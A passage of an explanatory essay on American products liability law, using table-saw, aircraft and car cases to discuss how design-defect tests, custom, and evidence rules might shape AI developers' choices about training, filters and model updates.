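# How liability law could shape the design choices of AI developers

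## How does liability law reach the design of a product?

Liability law lets someone who suffers harm make the person or company responsible pay for it. In the United States, state judges have made most of this law case by case, and state legislatures have added to it. One branch, products liability, lets injured users sue a product's maker. Since the 1960s, plaintiffs have used it to sue over manufacturing flaws in individual units and over the design that all units share. Companies that train and sell AI systems now face such suits too. A company that expects to defend its designs before a jury has a reason to choose them with the jury in mind, but people disagree about whether this makes products safer or only makes them look better in court.

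Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so a negligence trial focuses on the company's conduct. Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took reasonable care, but the plaintiff must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Roger Traynor, a justice of the California Supreme Court, argued for strict liability in 1944 on the grounds that a manufacturer can foresee and prevent hazards that the public cannot, and can insure against the remaining injuries and spread the cost over its customers. *Order out of Chaos* (Vetri, 2009) traces how this view won over the American Law Institute, a private body whose "Restatements" summarise state law. Courts often follow the Restatements but don't have to. The institute adopted strict liability for defective products in 1965, and state courts took it up very quickly.

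The institute's 1998 Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, divides defects into three kinds. Consider a table saw, which has a motor-driven blade sticking up through a flat table. A saw that leaves the factory with a cracked blade guard has a manufacturing defect, because it departs from its design. If the manual doesn't mention that the blade can throw wood back at the operator, the saw has a warning defect. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, shared by every unit, that makes the product unreasonably dangerous under the law. Keating points out in *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?* that strict liability for manufacturing defects is uncontroversial, because the normal saw supplies the standard for judging the defective one. There is no equally convenient standard for judging a design.

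### One injury, from complaint to payment

On 19 April 2005, Carlos Osorio, who worked for a flooring contractor, was cutting a piece of wood lengthwise on a Ryobi benchtop saw when his left hand slipped into the blade. His employer had bought the saw at Home Depot for $179. *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc* (Torruella, 2011), the appeal court's opinion, describes what followed.

Osorio's complaint alleged negligence and breach of an implied warranty that the saw was fit for ordinary use, a claim that takes the place of strict liability in Massachusetts. His case rested on the saw's lack of SawStop, a brake invented in 1999 by Stephen Gass, a physicist and patent attorney. The brake runs a small electrical charge through the blade. Contact with skin changes the charge, which releases a spring that drives a block into the teeth. According to *Nathan v. Techtronics Industries Co., Ltd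 et al* (Mariani, 2015), a ruling on a similar injury in Pennsylvania, the blade stops in about three milliseconds and the user typically gets a small nick. Gass had shown the brake to Ryobi in 2000.

The complaint is followed by discovery, when each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its witnesses under oath. Engineers' private reasoning about a design can then become evidence. For example, William Anderson, the plaintiff in the Middle District of Florida case *Anderson v. Techtronic Industries North America, Inc. et al*, had lost three fingers to another Ryobi benchtop saw. The company's experts testified that a flesh-detecting brake would have roughly doubled the saw's weight and raised its price tenfold. Anderson's lawyers responded with the company's internal documents, which put the added manufacturing cost in 2001 at less than $100 and the resulting retail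 price at $230.

Expert witnesses then argue over the alternative. At Osorio's trial, Gass, who held the patents and so was not a neutral witness, testified that the brake would add "less than $150" to the price of a saw. Under cross-examination he conceded that wet or pressure-treated wood could trigger it with no hand nearby, and the two sides disputed whether a saw that small could absorb the force of the stop. The jury had eight days to weigh the evidence, and it awarded Osorio $1.5 million. It also found him 35 percent at fault, but this did not reduce the award because he had also won on the warranty claim. The appeal court upheld the verdict.

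Other juries and judges saw similar facts differently. Anderson's jury found the saw defective but the company not negligent, and put 75 percent of the fault on Anderson. He received $26,949, which implies that the jury valued his injury at about $108,000. An Illinois jury sided with Ryobi against Brandon Stollings, but an appeal court ordered a new trial, according to Woodworking Network's *Court backs table saw operator suing Ryobi over injury*. Design suits need long discovery and costly experts, and Vetri concludes that only catastrophic injuries justify the expense. A judgment the size of Anderson's probably would not cover it. Many people with smaller injuries therefore never sue, so a maker pays for only part of the harm its design does.

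The awards to Osorio and Anderson were compensatory damages, which cover losses such as medical bills, lost earnings and pain. Punitive damages are added to punish the defendant and deter others. States generally reserve them for conduct worse than carelessness, such as knowingly disregarding a serious danger, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory sum will survive review. Internal documents are especially important here, because a memo showing that staff recognised a danger and did nothing is obvious evidence of disregard. Massachusetts allows punitive damages only where a statute provides for them. The appeal court was troubled when Osorio's lawyer urged the jury to "send a message" to Ryobi's management, because it had treated similar words in an earlier case as an improper request for punitive damages.

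Most suits settle before a verdict, usually for a sum that reflects what each side expects from a trial, so one large verdict changes the settlement value of similar pending cases. Some 60 similar suits against table-saw makers were pending around the time of Osorio's verdict, according to Woodworking Network's *Woodworking Industry News*. Often a liability insurer pays for the defence and the settlement, and at renewal it can raise the premium, exclude a type of claim or ask for changes to the product. If the insurer cannot tell a safer design from a more dangerous one, it charges both makers the same, which removes much of the pressure on the designer. Some states forbid insurance for punitive damages, so companies bear that part of the risk themselves.

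### Three ways to judge the same saw

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The test is well suited to hidden dangers. A saw whose blade started again after the user had switched it off would fail the test, however much a redesign might cost. An exposed blade is less likely to make a saw fail, because everyone knows that it cuts. In a Utah case described by the law firm FMG Law, the judge ruled for the manufacturer partly because an ordinary consumer could appreciate the danger of a saw without a brake.

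Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. This comparison resembles the federal judge Learned Hand's proposed formula for negligence, which requires a precaution when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If B is Gass's upper figure of $150 and an average blade injury costs $100,000, the brake is worth fitting when it prevents more than one such injury for every 667 saws over their working lives. Juries weigh other factors too. In Massachusetts, they also consider whether the safer design was mechanically feasible and how it would affect the product's usefulness.

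Section 2(b) of the 1998 Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability sets a narrower test. A design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm and leaving it out "renders the product not reasonably safe". The plaintiff has to show that the alternative was feasible and would have reduced the harm at acceptable cost. For the saw, that means evidence that the brake would have worked on a light, cheap benchtop model at the time of sale. Ryobi argued that it would not have. The company said the brake would make the saw heavier and more expensive, so Osorio was really asking the court to condemn all cheap portable saws. The appeal court disagreed, because the two sides had spent the trial debating a specific alternative.

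US states apply different tests, and scholars disagree about how many states apply each one. In *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009), Twerski and Henderson count 25 jurisdictions that clearly require proof of an alternative design, five of them by statute. They drafted section 2(b), so they are partly defending their own work. They argue that risk-utility balancing makes no sense without an alternative to compare, because the only question left would be whether a product such as a table saw should be sold at all. Keating replies that the drafters took one side of an unresolved dispute and presented it as settled law. He contrasts section 2(b) with a rule stricter on manufacturers, which California's supreme court adopted in 1978 and which lets a plaintiff win on either consumer expectations or risk-utility. For the risk-utility test, the court put the burden of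 proof on the manufacturer and let the jury consider whatever people had learned about the danger by the time of trial. Florida and Pennsylvania also let plaintiffs choose between the two tests.

The states that require an alternative design are hard to count. Twerski and Henderson include Massachusetts, but two years later the court in Osorio's case read the state's precedents as possibly allowing a verdict without one. Vetri finds that most plaintiffs in design cases offer much the same proof whatever the local test, so the difference between states may be smaller in practice than it looks. A designer in any state should expect a plaintiff's expert to describe a safer version of the product and ask why the company did not build it.

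Under a 1985 European directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, though European courts also admit evidence of risks and benefits. A 2024 directive, which expressly covers software, replaces the earlier one for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

### What counts as the design of an AI system

The saw cases turned on one missing part. An AI system's behaviour comes out of many decisions by its developer, the company that trains the model and decides how it behaves and how it is released. A plaintiff could attack any of these:

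- training data: the text, images and code from which the model learns, and what the developer removes first
- training for behaviour: the later stage at which the developer rewards some answers and discourages others, which affects how readily the model refuses a request or flatters its user
- system instructions: standing text that the model receives before the user's first message
- filters: separate programs that block or flag dangerous requests and answers
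- age checks: whether the company finds out that a user is a child, and what it changes if so
- memory: what the system keeps from one conversation to the next
- permitted autonomy: whether the system only answers, or can also run code, send messages and spend money without a person's approval
- testing: which dangers the developer looks for, and which results would make it hold a model back
- release: who gets access, whether outsiders can download the model, and how quickly the developer can change or withdraw it

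Developers can add some design features, such as a filter or an age check, to a finished model, as a manufacturer might add a guard to a blade. Training data is more like the blade, because it shapes the model itself. Plaintiffs in recent chatbot suits have begun to plead such design choices as defects, and courts are still working out how the tests for a design defect apply.

### Safer, or easier to defend

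A defensible design is one that a company chooses because it is easy to justify in court, whether or not it is the safest available. Simple arithmetic shows why a company might want one. Suppose it expects n lawsuits, loses each with probability p, pays damages D when it loses, and spends C on each defence. Its expected bill is

n × (p × D + C).

If a company faces 60 suits, each with a 30 percent chance of losing, damages of $1.5 million if it loses, and defence costs of $300,000 either way, its expected bill is $45 million. A design that prevented 40 percent of the injuries, and with them 40 percent of the suits, would cut that to $27 million. A design that prevented no injuries but lowered the chance of losing to 10 percent would save the same amount. The chance of losing and the defence costs are invented, but companies do face this choice, and they will tend to take the cheaper route.

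Traynor predicted that if makers have to pay for the harm their products do, they will find ways to reduce it. A rival prediction is that makers will instead reduce their chance of being held liable, by copying what competitors already sell or meeting whatever standard a judge is likely to respect, and injuries will stay at about the same level.

Table saws offer some evidence for each. Manufacturers responded to SawStop by fitting better blade guards and riving knives, which are curved plates behind the blade that stop the wood from pinching it and kicking back. They also had both written into the industry's voluntary standard. Fine Woodworking's *Appeals court upholds Osorio table saw verdict* (2011) called this "a huge step forward" and attributed roughly 40 percent of hand-to-blade contacts to kickback. But the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact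 Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) found no discernible change in the rate of blade injuries per saw in use from 2004 to 2018, although the new guards had been standard since 2010. Old saws stay in workshops for years, which would hide some of the benefit, and a survey of 2017 injuries gave some indication that the newer guards lower the risk. A guard only helps while it is on the saw, though, and Osorio, Anderson and the Pennsylvania plaintiff were all cutting without one.

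The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that requiring brake-like protection would bring net benefits of at least $1.28 billion a year, but it then withdrew the proposed rule (CPSC, 2025). That leaves lawsuits as the main legal pressure to adopt the brake.

Liability may even have helped to keep the brake off the market. Ryobi licensed Gass's technology in 2002, then joined other manufacturers in a venture to develop their own. According to Mariani, its director of engineering testified that the venture was meant to ensure that no single company adopted flesh detection alone and exposed the rest to liability. Once one company sells a safer saw, plaintiffs suing the others can point to it as a reasonable alternative design. SawStop accused the manufacturers of an illegal boycott, but its case ended in 2018 because it had sued too late, according to Justia's *SD3 II, LLC v. Black &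 Decker* (2018). Witnesses at Anderson's trial said the venture was meant to avoid paying Gass royalties, so the patent dispute alone could have kept the brake out of cheap saws.

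## Why might courts reward familiar designs over safer ones?

A company is easier to sue once a rival sells a safer design, but selling that design first may also be legally risky. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue in *Torts and Innovation* that American courts measure safety against custom, meaning what others in the same trade ordinarily do. A company that departs from custom therefore takes on extra legal risk, even if its new design injures fewer people.

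The argument is that departing from common practice is risky at trial. In a negligence case, a defendant who skipped a common safety practice has to explain why, and the jury may not accept the explanation. In a product case, a court is more likely to call a design unsafe if it differs from everyone else's. The link between custom and liability is tightest in medicine, where courts usually judge doctors by whether they did what other doctors customarily do.

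Parchomovsky and Stein add that two rules of evidence also favor conventional precautions over new ones. *Res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a jury infer negligence from an unusual accident involving something that only the defendant controlled, even if the plaintiff can't identify a specific mistake. A defendant who took conventional precautions can answer that the accident was not unusual. One who used a new precaution can't, so the case goes to the jury and the pressure to settle is strong. The *Frye* rule, which many state courts followed when the essay appeared, excludes expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus. This can exclude the best evidence for a new method, which is often too recent for a consensus to have formed.

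Parchomovsky and Stein illustrate the result with an imaginary doctor called Jane, who invents a new way to stabilise the heads of people with back injuries from car accidents. Her method costs the same as the customary treatment but permanently damages the spines of 2 percent of patients instead of 5 percent, so it would spare 30 of every 1,000 patients. But doctors who use the customary treatment may defeat all 50 of the resulting suits by showing that they followed custom, while Jane may lose all 20 of hers. If she expects this, she has good reason to keep her idea to herself.

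In effect, they say, the law taxes innovators and subsidises people who copy existing technology. Laboratory research rarely injures customers, so most of the liability begins when a product goes on sale. They therefore expect companies to develop and even patent safer designs without ever selling them, and to shift their research towards small improvements on what already exists. They still expect large enough improvements to reach the market, but at a higher price.

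### A safer design that costs more in court

The same thing can happen to a manufacturer. Its expected liability for a design is

injuries × chance a court finds a defect × loss per injury.

Suppose a familiar design causes 100 injuries, a new one would cause 60, and each injury costs $1 million. A court is less likely to find the familiar design defective than the new one, at least until a rival starts selling the new design. These figures are invented.

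| Design | Injuries | Chance a court finds a defect | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 100 | 10% | $10 million |
| New | 60 | 40% | $24 million |
| Familiar, once a rival sells the new design | 100 | 50% | $50 million |
| New, once it is common | 60 | 20% | $12 million |

At first, switching to the new design would prevent $40 million of harm but add $14 million to the company's expected liability, so a company that looked only at its legal costs would keep the more harmful design. The new design becomes cheaper only if the company's chance of losing in court is below about 17 percent, because 60 injuries × 16.7 percent × $1 million is about $10 million, the old design's expected liability. If the chance stays at 40 percent, the new design has to cause fewer than 25 injuries to be cheaper, a reduction of more than three quarters. This is why Parchomovsky and Stein expect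 liability to discourage moderate safety improvements more than big ones.

The example depends on the gap between 10 and 40 percent. A jury that applied the risk-utility test perfectly would not produce that gap, because it would count all the injuries under both designs and prefer the new one unless it cost far more to make or worked much worse. But juries don't see the 40 people whom the new design would spare, because those people never become plaintiffs and nobody can identify them. Someone the new design injures may be able to show that the familiar design would have prevented that particular injury, and can offer it as the safer alternative. Peter Huber, a critic of American product liability quoted in Henderson's *Tort vs. Technology*, thought that jurors also distrust anything unfamiliar. He wrote that "age, familiarity, and ubiquity" are what most persuade a layperson that a technology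 is legitimate.

The calculation changes once a rival sells the safer design, because plaintiffs can then cite it as a reasonable alternative design. Even if a developer's chance of losing a lawsuit over the new design stays at 40 percent, the familiar design becomes more expensive once the chance of losing over it passes 24 percent. At 50 percent, keeping the familiar design costs more than twice as much as switching.

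So each company would prefer that another go first. The first to adopt the safer design faces the early suits, with a 40 percent chance of losing, while companies that follow later can point out that the design is now common. If every established company reasons this way, the familiar design can survive for years even though they all know about the better one. One witness described the saw makers' venture as an agreement not to move separately. Such an agreement would make waiting safer for the companies but not for users.

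Newcomers have less reason to wait, because they have no existing product for the new design to discredit. Henderson adds that inventors working out of a garage or a dorm room often don't know or care about liability. They own little that a plaintiff could collect, and their investors can lose only what they put in. This helps new designs reach the market, but a founder who ignores lawsuits will also ignore whatever pressure they create to make the product safe.

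### How much protection does custom give?

American courts have long held that following industry custom is not a complete defence. If it were, companies would have no legal reason to improve on their competitors. One case that rejected this defence was *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the federal appeal court in New York. In March 1928, two tugs were pulling coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter behind a breakwater in Delaware. The two tugs missed the forecasts because their radios, which belonged to the masters personally, were not working.

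Only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs responsible anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. He wrote that courts must decide for themselves what care requires.

This limits Parchomovsky and Stein's argument, but less than it first appears to. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and one company had already fitted it. Hand said that when some people have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others too slack. The case therefore fits the third row of the table, where a rival has already moved. It also concerns a defendant that lagged behind, so it doesn't show how a jury would treat one that went ahead. A court can hold that following custom isn't enough and still let a plaintiff argue that departing from it was reckless. Hand conceded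 that an industry's customs may be persuasive.

Henderson, one of the drafters of section 2(b), accepts that tort law could discourage innovation but thinks American courts have mostly prevented this. His main reason is that they generally judge a design by what people could have known when the product went on sale. A new product may turn out years later to cause a disease nobody could have predicted, and having to pay for every case could destroy the company that sold it.

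The state-of-the-art defence protects a maker that can show that nobody could have known of the danger, or built the safer alternative, at the time of sale. Unlike custom, it concerns what was possible rather than what was usual. Radios, for example, were well within the state of the art in 1928, although most tug owners didn't supply them. California's 1978 rule gives makers less protection because it lets a jury use knowledge gained after the sale.

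The defence helps innovators only with unknown dangers, so it doesn't help Jane, who knows that her method will injure 2 percent of patients, or the company in the two-design example, which knows about its 60 injuries. It can even help the maker of the familiar design, because a plaintiff will struggle to prove that an alternative was possible if no company has tried to build one.

Henderson's second reason is that courts generally refuse to condemn a whole category of product. He imagines an "airbike", a propeller-driven seat that floats on a cushion of air. An injured rider could argue that the maker should have built a safer airbike, but not that it should have built a bicycle. New products are also harder to challenge because engineers have had less time to think of better versions. This is a good answer for products that really are new, but the protection seems weakest for safer versions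 of existing products, which matter most here. A saw with a brake, for example, belongs to an existing category, so a plaintiff injured by one can compare it with every other saw on the market.

Henderson is more convincing on evidence. Since 1993, federal courts have asked whether an expert's methods are scientifically sound instead of whether the field already agrees, and a number of states have followed them. That weakens the part of Parchomovsky and Stein's argument that relies on *Frye*. Henderson also objects to their two proposed reforms. The first would end custom's privileged status and have courts simply compare costs and benefits. The second would give worthwhile innovations the same status as custom. Henderson reads the first as a ban on evidence of custom and calls it "myopic", because an innovator may need that evidence to show that its design is safer than the usual one. A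 plaintiff may also need it to show that a missing safeguard was feasible. Parchomovsky and Stein concede that custom makes trials more predictable and protects defendants from a jury's whims, but they think the value of innovation is far greater.

Henderson accepts that custom sets the standard in medicine, and he defends the result. He thinks individual doctors should not experiment on their patients, and that society does better to leave new procedures to specialists at major medical centres. Jane might reply that somebody has to be willing to use the method afterwards.

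Neither side of this debate collected data. Parchomovsky and Stein infer incentives from legal rules, and Henderson calls his own assessment "empirically nonrigorous". The best direct evidence that custom shapes conduct comes from studies of doctors. Henderson's argument is also less secure now for AI developers, because it relies partly on courts' refusal to treat the informational content of software as a product, which recent suits over chatbots challenge.

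### When nobody knows what the standard is

Custom appeals to companies partly because the official standard is so vague. A developer that must make its product "reasonably safe" can't look up how safe that is, and will find out only when a jury decides. Richard Craswell and John Calfee modelled how this uncertainty affects a company that wants to maximise its profit. They presented the model in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985), *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, and published a journal article on the subject, Craswell and Calfee (1986), *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*.

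Uncertainty about liability can lead companies to take too little care or too much. They take too little when they have a fair chance of escaping liability whatever they do. Suppose a design causes $10 million of harm and the company expects to pay for it 20 percent of the time. A $1 million precaution would cut the harm to $7 million, for a net gain to society of $2 million. But the company's expected bill would fall by only $600,000, from $2 million to $1.4 million, so it would lose money by taking the precaution.

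A company will take too much care when a little extra greatly improves its chance in court. Suppose the harm is $10 million and the company has a 50 percent chance of having to pay for it. A precaution that costs $2 million but reduces the harm only to $9 million wastes $1 million. If it also cuts the chance of paying to 25 percent, the company's expected liability falls from $5 million to $2.25 million. The company buys the precaution because it saves $2.75 million for $2 million.

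In the model, *x* is the amount of risk the company takes, *L*(*x*) is the expected harm and *F*(*x*) is the chance that a court holds the company liable. The best level of risk for society is *x**, where any further precaution would cost more than the harm it prevents. The effect on the company's profit of taking slightly more risk than this is

[1 − *F*(*x**)] × *L*′(*x**) − *F*′(*x**) × *L*(*x**),

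where *L*′ and *F*′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise with risk. The first term is the extra harm that other people will bear because the company may escape liability. The second is the cost to the company of being more likely to pay for all the harm. If the first is larger, the company takes too much risk. If the second is larger, it takes too little.

Craswell and Calfee show that juries' mistakes need not cancel out, even if juries are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Companies tend to take too much care when the expected harm at the optimal level of care is large, and too little when the optimal level of risk is close to zero. A risk-averse company leans further towards caution.

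This complicates the popular remedy of multiplying damages by four when a company pays for only one in four of the injuries it should pay for. If a liable company pays for the whole loss, as it ordinarily does after an accident, the right multiplier is always smaller than that. If companies are already too careful, the multiplier is less than one, so courts should award less than the full loss. Courts could not easily calculate the right multiplier, as Craswell and Calfee recognise when they discuss the practical difficulties of adjusting damages or standards.

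In the model, a company chooses only how much care to take, and more care always means less harm. Real companies can also choose which precautions to take, and some precautions lower the chance of losing a lawsuit without lowering the harm. In the two-design example, the more familiar design is less likely to be found defective even though it causes more injuries. Uncertainty then pushes the company towards the wrong design as well as the wrong amount of care.

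Later work helps explain why companies might give something up for legal certainty. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) summarises a model in which greater uncertainty hurts firms when larger departures from the law are more likely to attract enforcement. Private lawsuits probably work roughly like this, since plaintiffs' lawyers prefer strong cases. A company can cheaply reduce this uncertainty by copying a competitor's design that has already survived a trial.

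### When a fix becomes evidence

When a company makes its product safer after an accident, the injured person can argue that it could have done so earlier. Federal courts usually keep this argument from the jury. Under *Rule 407* (2010) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a safety measure taken after the injury to prove negligence or a design defect. The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons. First, fixing a product doesn't amount to admitting fault. The committee quoted a nineteenth-century English judge who denied that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older", it must have been foolish before. Second, and more importantly, companies might put off making their products safer if every improvement could be used as evidence against them.

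Under one exception to the rule, a plaintiff may use the fix to show that a safer design was feasible, but only if the company disputes this. Henderson says that most defendants readily concede feasibility, which usually keeps the fix out of evidence. But a company that tells the jury the safer design would never have worked, as Ryobi did about the brake, risks letting in evidence that it later adopted that design.

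California took a different approach in *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974). Darrell Ault was a passenger in a Scout, an off-road vehicle, when it plunged 500 feet into a canyon. He blamed its aluminium gearbox. The trial judge let the jury hear that the manufacturer had switched to malleable iron three years after the accident, and the jury awarded Ault $700,000. The state's supreme court upheld the verdict because California's version of the rule covered only negligence and "culpable conduct", and Ault was also suing in strict liability.

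The court also doubted that the rule did any good. A property owner might hesitate to repair a staircase if the repair would count as evidence. But the court reasoned that a company making tens of thousands of vehicles would be foolish to keep selling a dangerous one just to protect itself in the first lawsuit, since doing so would invite many more.

Whether the California court's reasoning is right depends on how a fix changes a company's liability for past and future injuries. Suppose a company faces 100 suits over past injuries, each worth $1 million, and evidence of a fix would raise its chance of losing each one from 10 to 20 percent. The fix then adds $10 million to its expected liability. If the fix prevents 40 future injuries, and the company would have lost 10 percent of those suits as well, it saves only $4 million, so the company is $6 million better off delaying. But future plaintiffs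 could show that the company knew of the danger and did nothing. If it would therefore lose half of their suits, the fix saves $20 million, which exceeds the $10 million it adds. The court's reasoning is sound where juries can see what the company knew, but weaker where the company can plausibly deny knowing.

Justice Clark argued in dissent that carmakers change hundreds of things in each new model, often to save money or improve sales, and that a jury that hears about only one change may take it for an admission. Whether the rule should cover strict liability remains controversial, according to *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*, a section of a legal treatise. Since 1997, Rule 407 has expressly covered product defects, and federal courts apply it even where state policy is different. The evidence a jury hears about the same injury can therefore depend on which court hears the case.

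The federal rule, Rule 407, also doesn't cover safety changes made by someone who isn't a party to the suit. Such a person has no liability to fear, so they don't need the rule's encouragement to make the change. The Third Circuit applied this in *Diehl v. Blaw-Knox* (2004), where a road-widening machine built in 1970 had reversed over a labourer in 1999. His employer then welded a bumper across the exposed rear wheels, moved the reversing alarm to the back and added warning signs. The trial judge excluded evidence of these changes, and the jury found for the manufacturer, but the appeal court ordered a new trial because the employer wasn't a party. The same reasoning applies to a competitor that launches a safer product after the accident, although a judge may still exclude the evidence if nobody could have built that product when the defendant sold its own.

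The second gap is that Rule 407 covers only measures that follow the injury. The manufacturer had itself redesigned the machine to enclose the wheels in 1983, long after it built Diehl's machine but 16 years before his accident, so the appeal court told the trial judge to reconsider that evidence as well.

This timing rule is fairly simple to apply to a machine that stays in use for 30 years. But AI developers may change a model's training, filters or system instructions many times a year while millions of people use it, so almost every fix comes after some injuries and before others. Suppose a developer strengthens a chatbot's self-harm filter on 1 June. In federal court, someone harmed in May couldn't use the change to prove a defect, but a California state court could allow it as evidence in a strict liability claim. Someone harmed in July by an older version that the developer still offered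 to some customers could use the change in either court, if the judge thought it relevant.

Loosening a safeguard is even riskier for the developer. Suppose it had a strict filter in March, loosened it in April because users complained about needless refusals, and faces a claim over an injury in May. The March version came before the injury, so Rule 407 doesn't apply. The company also built and ran that version, so it would find it much harder to argue that a safer design wasn't feasible. The developer can still argue that the strict filter made the product worse, and it may be right. But the prospect of having that argument gives it a reason to retire old versions quickly, which is probably good for users. It also gives the developer a reason never to relax a safeguard, which may not be good for them.

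Frequent updates also weaken the state-of-the-art defence. A saw's design is fixed when the saw leaves the factory, so the court asks what its maker could have known then. But a developer that runs its model on its own computers could have changed the model as late as the morning of the injury. A court might reasonably treat each day's service as a new release and ask what the developer knew that day. The defence would then cover much less.

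## Did product liability make manufacturers safer or more conservative?

If courts favour familiar designs, the growth of American product liability should have changed what manufacturers sold and how many people their products injured. Lawsuits multiplied in the 1970s and 1980s, after state courts adopted strict liability. Economists have looked for the effects in accident records, research budgets, patents and product launches.

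A saw maker that fears lawsuits can respond in at least four ways: add a brake, shelve a new model, stop selling saws, or keep selling the same saw with a longer warning. People who argue about liability often fail to distinguish these responses. Shelving a new model, for example, hurts users only if it would have been safer or more useful than the saw they already have, even though it looks like lost innovation. Most studies measure only one of the four responses, so two studies can seem to contradict each other when they don't.

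### Why did old planes keep flying?

Small aircraft are the best-known case of old designs outlasting newer ones. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reviews two studies of the industry, by Robert Martin and Andrew Craig, both published in *The Liability Maze* (edited by Huber and Litan, 1991). Between 1976 and 1986, the manufacturers' yearly spending on fighting and paying claims rose from $24 million to $210 million.

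If lawsuits made planes safer, the rate of fatal accidents should have fallen faster as liability costs rose. Martin compared trend lines for two periods and found that the rate fell more slowly from 1970 to 1989 than from 1950 to 1969, when manufacturers did not yet face strict liability. Craig also found no sign that the lawsuits had reduced deaths. This evidence is weak because manufacturers may have made the easiest improvements first. Progress would then have slowed anyway, and it might have slowed even more without the lawsuits.

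Randy Nelson and James Drews went further in 2008, finding that strict liability had raised the accident rate because it depressed sales of new planes and left people flying older, more dangerous ones. This could happen even if liability made every new plane safer. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 planes, half of them old. Each year, 2 in every 1,000 old planes and 1 in every 1,000 new ones have a fatal accident, for a total of 150. If liability makes new planes 20 percent safer but so expensive that they make up only a quarter of the fleet, the total rises to 170.

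Manufacturers had other reasons to keep an old design in production. The Federal Aviation Administration requires a "type certificate" for each design, which involves meeting rules on matters such as structure, weight distribution and stability. A company that keeps building an approved plane avoids most of the work of getting a new certificate. Falling demand makes keeping the old design more attractive, because a new design's approval costs are spread over fewer planes. If approval cost $50 million, it would add $10,000 to the price of each of 5,000 planes, but $100,000 to each of 500. Liability can itself reduce demand by raising prices, so the effects of liability, certification and falling demand are hard to separate, and a trend line for one industry isn't enough to separate them.

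Planes fly for decades, so much of the manufacturers' liability cost in 1986 must have come from planes they had sold years before, and a safer new model would not have reduced that part. Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which generally bars suits against the manufacturer once a small plane is more than 18 years old. The act most helped companies with many old planes still in use. The manufacturer of a new plane still faces possible suits over it for 18 years.

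Cirrus Design took that risk by fitting its planes with a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft to the ground if the pilot loses control. Polinsky and Shavell credit the parachute with much of the company's rise to become the bestselling maker of four-seat, single-engine planes. So neither certification nor liability rules out a large safety improvement when buyers can see its value. But Cirrus's success doesn't show how many smaller improvements other companies never brought to market.

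### What made cars safer?

John Graham's chapter in *The Liability Maze* compares the effect of lawsuits with that of other pressures on vehicle makers. He studied five safety problems: the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, transmissions in Ford vehicles, the Jeep CJ's roll bar, airbags and seat belts, and all-terrain vehicles. He concluded that manufacturers had acted mainly to protect their reputations and satisfy regulators. Liability often contributed to safety improvements and sometimes sped them up, but he thought the other pressures would eventually have produced all of them.

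The Pinto's fuel tank was prone to explode in crashes. After wide publicity, the federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation, and it introduced a stricter standard in 1977. Ford also modified older Pintos that the standard didn't cover, even though plaintiffs could have treated the change as an admission of fault. Polinsky and Shavell take this as a sign that something other than lawsuits motivated Ford. But fear of lawsuits can also lead a company to make a fix, because it may expect more suits if it doesn't, as the California court reasoned in Ault's case. Lawsuits also generate publicity, so the effects of liability are hard to separate from those of reputation.

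Graham then compared national figures for deaths among car occupants from 1950 to 1988 with a measure of liability, and found no effect that he could distinguish from chance. In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), Goldberg and Zipursky object that his measure was crude, since it counted reported cases in a legal database in which plaintiffs blamed the car's design for their crash injuries, and that he had no figures for people who survived. In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell reply that fatal and non-fatal accidents tend to rise and fall together.

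The bigger problem is that a useful effect could be too small to see. If a fix prevents 50 deaths a year and lawsuits bring it forward by two years, the lawsuits save 100 lives, but nobody could pick out that difference among tens of thousands of road deaths a year. Graham concluded only that any benefit was too small to detect. He recommended stronger regulation and better safety information for buyers, and he wanted to give companies a defence in court if they corrected design defects promptly and kept improving safety.

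### Do wider accident figures help?

George Priest examined American accident statistics for the 1970s and 1980s and found no visible effect from the surge in lawsuits. His figures covered broad categories of accidents, including many that involved no defective product, so a modest improvement might not have shown up in them.

Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd (2007) studied states that limited liability between 1981 and 2000 and linked the reforms to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths overall, or roughly 1,200 a year, excluding road deaths. Their explanation, similar to Nelson and Drews's, is that liability raises the price of goods and services that protect people, so people use less of them.

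The economist Kip Viscusi concludes in a 2012 review of this research that "reductions in liability costs enhance safety", which is more than the study can support. The reforms included caps on damages for pain and suffering, which can protect doctors and other defendants as well as manufacturers, and the deaths included accidents that no product caused. A state's accident rate can also change for many reasons in 20 years, some of which may have coincided with the reforms. The result is a good reason to doubt that more liability always means fewer deaths, but it doesn't isolate the effect of design claims against manufacturers.

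Viscusi also compared states that allow punitive damages with states that don't. He looked at chemical accidents, accidental deaths and several other risks, and found no statistically significant evidence that punitive damages deter any of them.

### When are customers and regulators enough?

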